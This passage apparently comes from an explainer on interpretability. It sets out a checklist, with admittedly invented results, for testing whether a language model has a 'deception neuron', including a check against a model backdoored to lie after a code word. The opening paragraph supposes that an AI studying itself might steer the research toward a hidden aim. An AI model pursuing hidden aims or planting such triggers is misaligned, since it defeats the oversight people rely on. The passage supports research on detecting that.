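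Simon and colleagues expect that, at least for a time, major progress will come from human experts working with AI, although some people think AI systems will understand themselves before humans do and that humans therefore have little reason to try. They add that safety requires some human oversight "unless one trusts the AIs to fully police themselves". Caution is especially important when the agent doing the research is the same model as the one under study, because if it had a hidden aim, it would be running the search for that aim.

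### A checklist for a "deception neuron"

Imagine a company announces that neuron 412 in its language model is a "deception neuron". Its researchers collected 500 replies the model gave when instructed to lie and 500 it gave when instructed to be honest. They tested the 10,000 neurons in one layer at a significance threshold of 0.001, found 14 hits and chose the one with the largest difference. The table lists further checks, with invented results.

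| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the labels fit the concept? | Count only false replies to questions that the model otherwise answers correctly | Neuron 412 still fires on most of them |
| Is it a fluke? | Test the 14 neurons on new replies | Five pass, including neuron 412 |
| Would a random network do as well? | Find the best neuron in each of 99 random versions | None is as good as neuron 412 |
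| Does the method work when the answer is known? | Repeat the search in a model trained to give false answers after a code word | It finds a neuron that detects the code word |
| Is a neuron the right unit? | Train a probe on the layer without neuron 412 | The probe is almost as accurate as before |
| Does the model use the neuron? | Set it to zero, then do the same to other neurons that are equally active | False replies fall from 90 to 70 per cent, but only to 89 for the others |
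| What does the neuron do? | Ask the model to write a villain's lines for a play | It fires as strongly as it did on the lies |
| Does the result hold elsewhere? | Repeat the work on three copies trained from different random starts | Each copy has several neurons like it |
| Is it useful? | Compare it with an ordinary probe for catching lies | The probe catches more |

The company did find a real response that affects some of the model's answers. But the code word shows that its method can mistake a trigger for deception, and the probe shows that the information can also be found outside neuron 412. The villain's lines are the most damaging result for the "deception neuron" label, because writing a play isn't deception. A better label might be "the model is speaking as someone else". If that label is right, neuron 412 should also fire when the model translates an honest first-person speech,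 whereas a deception neuron should not.
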